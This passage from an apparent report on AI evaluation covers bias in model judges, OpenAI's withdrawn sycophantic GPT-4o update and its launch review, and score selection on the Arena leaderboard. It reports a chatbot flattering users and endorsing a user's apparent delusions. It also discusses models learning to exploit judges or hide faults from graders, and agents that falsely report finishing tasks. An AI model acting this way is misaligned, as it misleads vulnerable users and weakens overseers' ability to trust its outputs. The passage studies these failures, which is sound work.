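Physicians aren't a perfect standard either. In Feng and colleagues' study, every system won more accuracy comparisons than it lost when its answer was longer. GPT-5.5's answer was shorter in 83 per cent of its comparisons. The physicians may have been rewarding length, although GPT-5.5 also came last on the quality of its sources, where length mattered least. OpenEvidence, whose system won, supplied the questions and sent out the survey.

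### Position, length, formatting and self-preference

Early model judges often chose whichever answer came first. Soumik tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on pairs in which neither answer deserved to win, and measured position bias as the share of verdicts for one side minus the share for the other. It was at most 0.04. The bias may not be gone, since Soumik also cites a 2026 benchmark by Bellibatlu on which eight of nine judges kept choosing the first option. A developer can guard against it by showing the judge each pair in both orders and counting a win only if the verdict stays the same.

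Length bias depended on the model. Meta's Llama 3.3 (+0.44) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.40) strongly favoured padded answers. GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answer. All five models usually recognised when a longer answer was more complete.

Formatting had the largest effect. When two answers had the same content but one used headings and lists, the bias towards the formatted answer ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of that bias could reflect the formatted answers being easier to read, so Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted version 57 per cent of the time on average, while four of the five models chose it 73 to 97 per cent of the time. A developer that trained its chatbot to use more lists could therefore see its score rise with no change in substance. All five models are now old, so newer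 judges may have different biases.

The evidence on whether AI judges favour their own answers is mixed. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own in Feng and colleagues' study. After adjusting for each judge's overall leniency, Afrasyab found that judges gave higher marks to models from their own company, by enough to change which model looked safest. But Buckley and colleagues found no systematic self-preference on the four sets of cases where they tested for it.

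Some apparent self-preference occurs because a judge that can't answer a question may also fail to see that its own answer is wrong. To separate this from real self-preference, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge favours both equally, it is bad at that question rather than biased towards its own answer. About half of the earlier findings they retested lost statistical significance, though some self-preference remained. Most of the models they used were old.

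Hiding the source of an answer seems to reduce AI judges' bias towards their own answers. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a task with no correct answers and found that judges no longer favoured their own choices when they didn't know who had made them. When the researchers labelled a choice as the judge's own, the judge scored it higher, even if another model had made it.

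### Does replacing raters reduce scrutiny?

A model judge is in effect one rater. A developer that replaces 300 people with a single judge can collect a million ratings, but any bias in that judge will affect all of them. The developer also loses people who might report a problem that wasn't on the form, such as a chatbot that has started to encourage a user's delusions. And if the developer uses the same judge to train a model and then to approve it, the model may have learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses, much as Wen and colleagues' models learned to win human approval without becoming more accurate.

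A developer can also get a better score by choosing a more lenient AI judge. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test of laboratory planning, regraded 20 tasks with Claude Opus 5 in place of GPT-5.6 Terra. All nine systems scored higher, by 5.7 points on average, and Claude Opus 5 itself gained the most, at 10.6 points. The ranking hardly changed. But if a customer had required a score of at least 50 per cent, one system would have passed with the first judge and three with the second. The researchers did nothing improper, since they published both sets of scores. A developer that privately tried several judges and reported only the scores from the most lenient one would be much harder to catch.

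However, the human raters whom a model judge replaces may not have been scrutinizing answers closely. A GlobalLogic rater who asks Gemini about anything unfamiliar isn't an independent check on Gemini. A model judge doesn't tire or lose pay for working slowly, and it can read every answer instead of a sample. If some contractors are secretly copying from a chatbot, a developer that switches to a model judge at least knows where its ratings come from.

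An AI judge can also find faults that would be too expensive to look for with human graders. Buckley and colleagues showed GPT-5 medical cases a little at a time and graded thousands of its answers with a small model they had trained on physicians' scores. On one set of published cases, after seeing about 40 words or fewer, GPT-5 got credit for 42 per cent if the right diagnosis could appear anywhere in a list of ten, but only 12 per cent if it had to be the top diagnosis. The model judge's grades revealed how much the generous scoring rule had been rewarding guesses.

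A good judge may also need little expert work. After the small model was trained on 93 physician-scored answers from two cases, its agreement with physicians on the difficult diagnoses rose from 46 to 61 per cent. Giving the untrained model scored examples in its instructions didn't help consistently. But training on experts' scores also passes on their habits, and Buckley and colleagues suspect that one of their judge's doubtful verdicts reflects the leniency of the physicians it learned from.

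Whether a model judge adds to scrutiny depends on how the developer checks it before and after the switch. The developer needs to measure how much the judge disagrees with experts on the developer's own tasks, and repeat this whenever the judge or the model under test changes. *AI Consilium* (2026), a medical benchmark, recommends validating a judge separately for each criterion, because a judge that is reliable on clarity may be unreliable on safety. For rare, serious faults, the developer should plant known examples and count how many the judge catches. BIABench's result of 4 out of 8 is compatible with a true rate from about 16 to 84 per cent, while 100 planted faults would narrow the margin to about 10 points either way.

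The developer should also choose the judge, its instructions and the pass mark before seeing any scores. It should hide which model wrote each answer, and use a different judge to approve a launch than the one it used in training. A judge from another company would reduce self-preference, though it might still make many of the same errors.

The last condition is how the company uses the money it saves. Suppose it replaces 20,000 ordinary human ratings at $5 each with a model judge's ratings at 1.5 cents each, which cuts the cost from $100,000 to $300. If it spends the $99,700 it saves on expert ratings at $20 each, it gets almost 5,000 of them, and its evaluation will probably improve even if the judge turns out to be useless. If it keeps the money, its evaluation depends entirely on the judge. Having experts check a sample of the judge's ratings can correct the judge's bias. But by the formula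 given earlier, even a free judge makes the result more precise than the experts' ratings alone only if it disagrees with the experts on fewer than 25 per cent of items. OpenAI's GDPval grader disagreed with experts on 34 per cent.

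## Why did OpenAI release an update its own testers doubted?

In April 2025, experienced staff at OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and some of them thought it behaved oddly. OpenAI released it anyway but withdrew it within days because the chatbot flattered people and endorsed almost anything they told it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for speaking their truth.

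Two detailed accounts describe what happened. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explains how the company reviews updates and admits that launching this one was a mistake. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation from November, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI chose what to disclose in its account, and some of the Times's sources were anonymous, so the facts that appear in both are the safest to rely on.

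### The review, stage by stage

OpenAI's engineers made many versions of the update, each trained slightly differently. They began with offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions before any user sees it. These covered maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept the few versions that scored highest on intelligence and safety.

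The safety evaluations were the only stage that OpenAI described as "blocking". They mostly tested whether a malicious user could do direct harm with the model, though OpenAI also checked its answers about suicide and health. OpenAI had tests for hallucination (making up facts) and deception too, but used them "more to track overall progress rather than block a launch directly". The blocking tests weren't designed to catch a chatbot encouraging a user's delusions, because such a user isn't malicious.

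OpenAI then ran A/B tests, giving a small number of users the new versions and comparing their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. Employees came to call the winning version HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

Expert testers also spent time talking to the model, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", and judged whether its answers felt helpful and respectful.

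| Stage | Result for HH | Could it block the launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally good | No blocking rule disclosed |
| Safety evaluations | Among the best candidates | Yes, mostly for harm by malicious users |
| A/B tests | Won | No blocking rule disclosed |
| Vibe checks | "Felt" slightly off | Only if managers chose to act on them |

The two accounts seem to differ on the order of the tests. OpenAI lists vibe checks before A/B tests, while Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the vibe check as one more test after HH had won the A/B test. If the vibe check came later, the testers were objecting to a version that managers already had good reason to think users wanted.

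### How users' approval entered the training

OpenAI trains a model on a score that combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Lambert (2025) infers in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict the clicks, and that the chatbot could probably get high scores from it too easily.

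OpenAI believes that the changes in the update, taken together, weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.4 and 0.9. The primary signal alone favours candour. If thumbs make up a share t of the total score, the two answers get

candid: 0.8 − 0.4t

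flattering: 0.5 + 0.4t.

The flattering answer scores higher once t exceeds 0.375. At t = 0.2, the candid answer still leads by 0.72 to 0.58, but at t = 0.4 it trails by 0.64 to 0.66. The primary signal disfavors flattery as strongly as before, but it has too little weight to determine which answer scores higher.

The example also shows how testing changes separately can miss a fault. OpenAI's engineers test many adjustments independently and then combine them. If two adjustments each shift 20 per cent of the weight towards user approval, each looks harmless alone, but together they reverse the result. OpenAI similarly said that better use of feedback, memory and fresher data had each looked beneficial but may have made the model sycophantic when combined. Employees gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries a simpler explanation, that the training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked.

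Users' approval had been shaping GPT-4o for some time. According to a Wall Street Journal report by Sam Schechner and colleagues, reproduced in Low (2025), *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices, using a method it called internally "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. People who worked on the model said some staff had warned that overusing these signals could make it unsafe.

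### Why the A/B test couldn't check the training

OpenAI trained the update partly to win users' approval, then used the A/B test to find out whether users approved. The test used new conversations with real people, so it would still have exposed a model that had learned to score well with a reward model without pleasing users. But if users liked something that was bad for them, their approval would count in the model's favour in both training and the test.

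Suppose an update leaves the substance of every answer unchanged but makes half the answers more flattering, and users pick the flattering version 60 per cent of the time. The update will win 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 55 per cent of comparisons. With 100,000 comparisons, the margin of error is about 0.3 points, so the result looks conclusive even though no answer is more useful. One person who worked on GPT-4o told the Journal that a company can train a model to share users' preferences in side-by-side comparisons and then "max out the score".

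A higher rate of returning users is also weak evidence that an update has helped them, because people return to a chatbot they depend on as well as to one that is useful. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Times that the company tracks returning users because it sees their return as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful. But in OpenAI's research with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which included a month-long study of 981 people, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused this, since lonely people may talk to chatbots more.

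The A/B test may well have measured users' tastes correctly. The public complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not have been typical. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a less agreeable model that August, so many people objected that it gave paying subscribers the old one back. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Someone who enjoys one flattering answer in a side-by-side test may feel insulted by the fiftieth, or may come to believe the flattery.

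### The warning and the rollback

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, ran the vibe check that Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe. Its members thought HH did too much to keep conversations going and validated users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

OpenAI gives a milder account of the warning. It says some testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, some were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed sycophancy on Slack but left it out of its formal feedback. The Times article implies that the Slack channel existed before the launch but doesn't date it.

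The managers deserve more blame if the Times's version is correct. In OpenAI's version, they overruled a vague impression, but in the Times's, somebody had already named the fault, and it was one that models are supposed to avoid under the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because the users who had tried the model liked it. Neither account says who made the decision, and three months later Georgetown Law listed the approval process among its open questions.

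OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI told users that they now had an earlier version with more balanced responses. OpenAI had released this version, which employees called GG, in late March. But Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. The rollback therefore reduced the sycophancy but didn't eliminate it.

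### A missing test, trust in numbers or a preference for engagement?

According to both accounts, OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and the company was researching mirroring and emotional reliance, but that research hadn't become part of the review. The Times also reports that OpenAI was already working on sycophancy tests and that its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

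Managers received the warning as an impression instead of a number because OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. The missing test doesn't fully explain the launch, because a bad score might not have stopped HH either. OpenAI already had tests for hallucination and deception and mostly used them to track progress. It would probably have treated a sycophancy score the same way unless it had changed that policy.

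Lambert thinks the decision was an honest mistake. He estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before release, and almost all of them looked good. Researchers spend their careers improving measurable results, so they tend to trust numbers over a gut feeling. He also says people who train model behaviour at several AI companies told him that increasing user retention "isn't remotely on their radar". OpenAI's quick and fairly candid admission fits this explanation.

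But the people who train a model may not know why product managers choose one version over another, and Lambert was writing six months before the Times reported that return rates had helped HH win. Trust in the numbers also doesn't explain why the testers' doubts led to no further check. OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle and hadn't announced it, so a week's delay wouldn't have broken a public promise. OpenAI could also have had experts examine a few hundred of HH's answers cheaply.

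There is good evidence that OpenAI valued engagement. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the Times that the company hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success. According to the Journal report that Low reproduces, internal dashboards showed GPT-4o's contribution to daily active users, and managers praised it in company meetings. One person who worked on the model called the increase a "'wow' bump".

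There is much less evidence that anyone knowingly accepted flattery to get more engagement. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a summary of the Times investigation, says that management approved HH to prioritise engagement metrics. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write only that "performance metrics won out over vibes", and those metrics included a preference for HH's answers as well as the return rate. The rollback also suggests that OpenAI didn't put engagement above everything else, although by then public anger had made HH hard to keep.

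The most likely explanation combines all three. Managers could sincerely trust the numbers, but commercial goals had helped determine what was measured. In early 2023, OpenAI started tracking how often people returned, but more than two years later it still had no launch test for sycophancy. That is surely partly because counting returning users is easier than measuring flattery. But Anthropic's test shows that measuring it was possible, and OpenAI's own Model Spec gave it a reason to try. The multitask model predicts this result when a company rewards what it can already measure, even if nobody acts in bad faith.

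### What OpenAI promised and what it has done

In its account of 2 May, OpenAI promised to:

- treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even on qualitative signals and even when A/B tests look good;
- give more weight to spot checks and hands-on testing;
- add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process, and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests;
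- test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec;
- let volunteers try some models in an "alpha" phase before launch;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

Outsiders could verify little of this at first. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had neither published technical details of its fixes nor arranged independent verification.

The company did publish a sycophancy test the next month. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report released with GPT-5, gave the latest GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 0.145 on a fixed set of messages, where lower is better. The main GPT-5 chat model scored 0.052, and the version that reasons at length scored 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers from the chat model were 69 per cent less common among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying users. This was an important improvement on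 the HH review, because OpenAI was now using an A/B test to look for a fault as well as to learn what users liked.

But OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same grader produced both the training and test scores, GPT-5 may have learned to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the grader recognises. *GPT-5s Are Alive* calls the reduction in obvious sycophancy a large improvement but argues that, in the long run, training against a particular fault may teach models to hide it better.

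The published scores then became less informative about sycophancy. The safety sections of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the models that became ChatGPT's defaults in August 2026, include tests on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm but no sycophancy score. Emotional reliance is related to sycophancy but differs from it, since a chatbot can praise a terrible business plan without making anyone emotionally reliant on the chatbot. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy privately.

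OpenAI has expanded its offline evaluations in other ways. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says that OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced unsatisfactory answers by 65 to 80 per cent. Its 2026 tests simulate long conversations that change in response to the model, and the August report includes tests of how well models meet OpenAI's standards for teenagers. But Georgetown Law (2025) noted that OpenAI hadn't described in detail how it identified problematic conversations, and questioned how independent the clinicians were.

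Independent studies also suggest that the models improved. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that researchers from City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs. These findings are better evidence than OpenAI's own scores, but they don't show that OpenAI changed who can stop a launch.

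The August 2026 launch is the most useful public evidence on the promise to block launches. In OpenAI's simulated conversations about self-harm, 9.9 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies broke the company's safety policy, compared with 3.3 per cent for the model it was replacing. OpenAI called the difference statistically significant but launched the model anyway, explaining that it had seen no increase in undesirable responses during online experiments. It promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the offline and online results differed. It had made almost the same promise with GPT-5.5 Instant three months earlier.

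As in the HH decision, a good result with real users outweighed a warning from another source. But some differences favour OpenAI. The online experiments looked for harmful responses as well as approval. The simulated conversations were deliberately hard, and GPT-5.6 Sol still did better on them than GPT-5.5 Instant had at its launch in May. OpenAI also published the bad result.

The online result is more reassuring if the experiment was large, but OpenAI didn't give its size. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 normally contains a harmful reply and an update triples the rate. In a trial of 10,000 conversations, the company would expect three harmful conversations instead of one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 100,000 conversations, it would expect 30 instead of 10, and the increase would be hard to miss.

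OpenAI hasn't publicly described blocking a launch because testers disliked a model's behaviour. It may have blocked several, since the public rarely hears about versions that are never released. The Journal reported that in December 2025 executives overruled employees who wanted to delay GPT-5.2, but those employees wanted more time to improve the model and aren't known to have raised a fault like HH's. Outsiders also can't tell how much weight OpenAI now gives vibe checks. The safety sections of the two 2026 reports mention online experiments but no alpha phase, though OpenAI had promised one only "in some cases".

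OpenAI's record of telling users about updates is mixed. Its August report lists the May and June updates to GPT-5.5 Instant separately and discloses where the new models did worse, which is more than it told users about HH. But it published its detailed results for an October 2025 update on 27 October, more than three weeks after launch. Researchers have also had trouble keeping track of model changes. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared GPT-4o with GPT-5 in 14 long scenarios, through both the chat website and the API, which software developers use. The results from the same API connection completely reversed between tests two months apart.

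OpenAI told the Journal that it had also adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence. It hasn't published the weights, so outsiders can't check. In a December 2025 memo to staff about improving ChatGPT, sent as Google was catching up, Altman called for "better use of user signals".

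## Do public leaderboards reward careful evaluation?

Unlike OpenAI's private A/B test, which compared versions of its own model, public leaderboards compare models from rival developers, who can then advertise the results. The best known is Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was called LMArena until 2026. Visitors had cast 82 million votes by June 2026, according to AI Engineer's *AI model evaluation and leaderboards*. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite their Arena rankings when they launch models.

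### From votes to ratings

On Arena, a visitor types any request and gets answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie, and the site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names appear don't count towards the rankings.

A simple win rate would flatter a model that mostly faced weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength π and predicts that model A will beat model B with probability

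π(A) / (π(A) + π(B)).

This is the formula that developers use to fit reward models, with π in place of e^r. Arena reports strengths as scores on a scale like the one for chess players, where the same probability is

1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score)/400)).

If model A scores 1,400 and model B scores 1,350, A should win 57 per cent of their comparisons. A lead of 100 points would raise that to 64 per cent. For closely matched models, one percentage point of win rate corresponds to about 7 points of score. Arena chooses the scores that best fit all the votes, so it can rank two models that have never been compared directly.

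### Meta's Llama 4 submission

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. The launch announcement, which the blogger Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, advertised an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" that people could not download. The score put that version in second place. The Decoder (2025) reported that Arena published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version, which showed that it gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons.

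In a statement quoted by Willison, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena promised to update its rules and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Meta replied that it experiments with all sorts of versions and that this one was optimised for chat. In Meta's defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules didn't expressly forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the name. But Meta didn't mention that the score didn't apply to the downloadable version.

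Every vote for the experimental version may have been honest, and Arena may have counted them all correctly. Better checks on voters wouldn't have prevented the misleading result, because it came from Meta's choice of which model to enter.

### Picking the best of many scores

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tried many more versions than the public saw. They analysed 2 million comparisons involving 243 models from 42 developers. To find models in private testing, they collected random comparisons between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. They attributed 27 models to Meta and 10 to Google, and another 16 to Meta on a separate leaderboard for images. These counts are approximate because models can be wrong about who made them. The period also included the run-up to Llama 4.

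Arena gave developers their private scores and published a score only if the developer released the model. A developer could therefore enter many versions and release the one that scored highest.

Publishing only the best score from several versions of a model would inflate the result even if all the versions were equally good. With 1,000 votes, the margin of error on a win rate is about 3.1 percentage points, or 22 points of score. A single model has a 2.5 per cent chance of scoring more than 22 points too high. But if a developer enters 27 identical models, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.975^27, or about 50 per cent. The table shows how far the best score would exceed the true one on average.

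| Identical models entered | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues, several of whom worked at Cohere, tried this on the real leaderboard, where Cohere competes. They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the difference was ordinary noise because the margins of error overlapped. That is correct, but a developer still benefits from that noise if it can publish only the higher score.

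The two sides disagreed more about the size of the effect. In a simulation, Singh and colleagues found gains of 50 points or more from entering 10 or 20 versions of a model. Arena objected that the spread of the simulated scores was arbitrary, and put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 points in the table. Arena also said that the gain disappears as new votes come in, and that any large increase must come from a better model.

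Real versions do differ, though, so picking the best score selects for quality as well as luck. If the versions' true scores typically vary by 15 points and random error adds another 11, the best of 27 would score about 37 points above the average version, with about 24 points from real differences and 13 from luck. New votes would remove only the 13 points from luck. The other 24 would come from being better at winning votes, whether through more accurate answers or, as with Llama 4, a style that voters like.

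### Unequal access to votes

Private testing also gives developers data, because each comparison sends a real person's request to the models that answer it. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of all Arena data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7 per cent between them. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34 per cent of comparisons. The highest figure for Reka, a small start-up, was 3.3 per cent.

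Arena said that any developer could test as many versions as its capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine since January, more than OpenAI or xAI. It also said it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience. It put the share of open models at 40.9 per cent and said the paper had wrongly counted only 8.8 per cent. But the paper's separate figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6 per cent, which is close to Arena's figure.

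The data are useful partly because some requests recur. Of the requests that Cohere received through Arena in December 2024, 7.3 per cent appeared again word for word in January. To see how much a developer could gain, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data. They compared the copies with a Meta model on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult Arena requests. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5 per cent of the time, while the copy that got 70 per cent of its training examples from Arena won 49.9 per cent. On a general knowledge test, that copy scored slightly lower than the one trained without Arena data, at 65.9 per cent against 66.5.

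Arena fairly objected that an AI judge, not voters, had scored these answers, so the experiment doesn't measure how many points a developer would gain on the live leaderboard. But rankings on Arena-Hard closely match those from Arena's voters, so training on the data would probably help on the live leaderboard too.

### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score, including those for private versions, and suggested limiting each developer to three versions at a time. Arena has adopted neither proposal. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers can still test several unnamed versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a version before testing ends.

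The policy does make it harder to repeat what Meta did. A developer that launches a model on Arena before its general release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. If the released model differs, Arena removes that model until it can be retested. In April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still let developers choose a system prompt (standing instructions that can change a model's style) for tests of public models. The current policy doesn't mention this option.

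Since September 2025, Arena has also marked a privately tested model's score as "preliminary" until it has collected enough votes after release. In the example with 27 identical models, the winner starts with 1,000 votes and a score 22 points too high. Another 2,000 votes would reduce the excess to about 7 points. But the preliminary score is public at launch, when a developer most wants a number to advertise.

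### Arena's customers and its checks on voters

Arena became a company in April 2025 and now makes money from the developers it ranks. In September 2025, it began selling detailed analyses of how its visitors judge models. LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it worked with. *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*, by Roof and Drew, adds Microsoft. Customers pay based on usage, and annualised revenue rose from $30 million in December to $100 million in June 2026. In October, investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*.

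These customers have an interest in keeping private tests private. If Arena published every score, a developer might test fewer versions or take its business elsewhere, while the people misled by an inflated score pay Arena nothing. But a high ranking is worth advertising only if people trust the leaderboard, so Arena would lose customers if it became known for favouring them. There is no public evidence that it has changed a score for a customer. Arena publishes its ranking code and some of its votes, so outsiders can check part of its work. However, Singh and colleagues found that the published data leave out private tests, so they don't show how many versions a developer tried.

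Arena has much less reason to tolerate bad votes, and it has added several checks on them. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), it strengthened two filters in July 2025. One removes votes on very common requests, which are about 10 per cent of all votes, and the other removes votes from conversations in which the visitor tries to find out which model is answering. In September 2025, Arena began removing votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) shows that without such defences, an attacker could promote a favoured model.

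In May 2026, Arena started counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. It found that these voters favoured the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if they came from the same developer as the model used earlier in the chat. Arena corrected for both biases in its calculations.

These checks can catch cheating, carelessness and some shared biases. The changelog has no mention of planted items or experts who re-rate ordinary votes. A visitor who reads both answers attentively and prefers the one with a false legal deadline would pass every check. Arena has the expertise to correct cheap ratings with expert ones, since its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, is lead author on the study behind the $100,000 example.

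### The case for voting

Arena still has advantages over a developer's own evaluation. The developer can't choose lenient raters, and the voters don't know whose answer they are reading. Visitors ask what they want to know, which may include things an evaluation team would never have thought to test. Their requests also change over time, so a model can't simply memorise the test. AI Engineer notes that the project's 2024 paper found that visitors' votes agreed well with expert ratings. Even Singh and colleagues say in their conference slides that large-scale evaluation by users can be valuable if done right.

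Arena's visitors aren't typical AI users. Many are software developers, and a released sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about Star Trek but none about Chaucer.

With 10,000 votes, the margin of error on a score is about 7 points. That is precise enough to separate good models from mediocre ones but may not be enough to identify the best one. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that removing 0.003 per cent of the votes could change the top model. They looked for the most influential votes, so losing a few at random would rarely matter. Still, when a developer advertises first place, its model may be tied with another. Arena now makes such ties visible by showing the best and worst rank each model could have given the margins of error.

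Arena also adjusts scores for style, which helps correct for raters' known preference for length and formatting. It adds a term for style to the Bradley-Terry formula and estimates from the votes how much style affects a model's score. Suppose model A leads model B by 50 points, but its answers are longer and the extra length accounts for 30 of those points. The adjusted lead is 20 points. The adjustment is imperfect because extra length sometimes makes an answer better. It also works only for features that Arena can measure across millions of answers, and a confident tone is harder to measure than word count.

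Arena has been open about some of its own mistakes. In September 2026, it changed its score for how well AI agents respond to users' corrections, because the old version gave models credit for fixing a mistake after a user pointed it out but none for getting things right the first time. Arena explained the fault publicly and said it would release recalculated scores.

### Which checks cost a developer votes

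Competition for votes rewards a developer for finding faults that visitors can see. If a model ignores half of a request or writes code that doesn't run, fixing the problem should raise its score. The incentive is weaker for faults that visitors don't notice, and a fix can lower the score if it makes answers less pleasant to read.

Suppose experts find that a model is too confident about legal and medical questions, and the developer's fix makes 20 per cent of its answers more cautious. If voters chose the old versions half the time but choose the new ones only 40 per cent of the time, the model's overall win rate falls by 2 percentage points and its score falls by about 14 points. In Cohere's experiment, four models fell within a gap of 17 points, so the developer could drop several places for making its model more accurate. In the earlier formula for whether a check is worthwhile, the lost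 ranking adds to D, the cost of acting on a fault.

No developer is known to have skipped a check or left a fault in place to protect its Arena score. Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 for Arena voters and advertised the result, but released a different model to the public. The tuning therefore misled people about the model more than it changed the model they got. Arena's newer rule closes the gap between the tested model and the released one, but a developer that wants votes for a chatty style now has to give that style to all its users. Developers would have a reason to please users even without Arena, as OpenAI's private tests of GPT-4o showed.

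The effect therefore depends on how much a developer's sales rely on its ranking, and outsiders can't measure this. It is probably strongest for general chatbots, whose buyers have little else to compare, and weaker for products like legal assistants, which a law firm can test on its own cases.

A leaderboard could also reward developers for finding faults that voters overlook. In October 2026, Arena launched an Alignment Index, which ranks AI agents by how often they take unauthorised actions, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely report that they have finished a task. If customers use the index to choose models, developers will have a commercial reason to look for these faults before launch.

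## Does competition shorten testing before release?

A developer can lose its lead within weeks. Fortune (2026) reported in early September that a new Meta model had overtaken all of Google's models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely followed ranking, leaving Google's best in tenth place. When leads are this short, a developer that spends an extra month on testing may lose much of what the model could have earned.

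### The Financial Times report

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, based on accounts from eight people familiar with the testing (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that testers had about six months with GPT-4 but only days with o3, which OpenAI was about to launch. Sources said OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. One person testing o3 said, "Because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster" (Outsource Accelerator, *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*).

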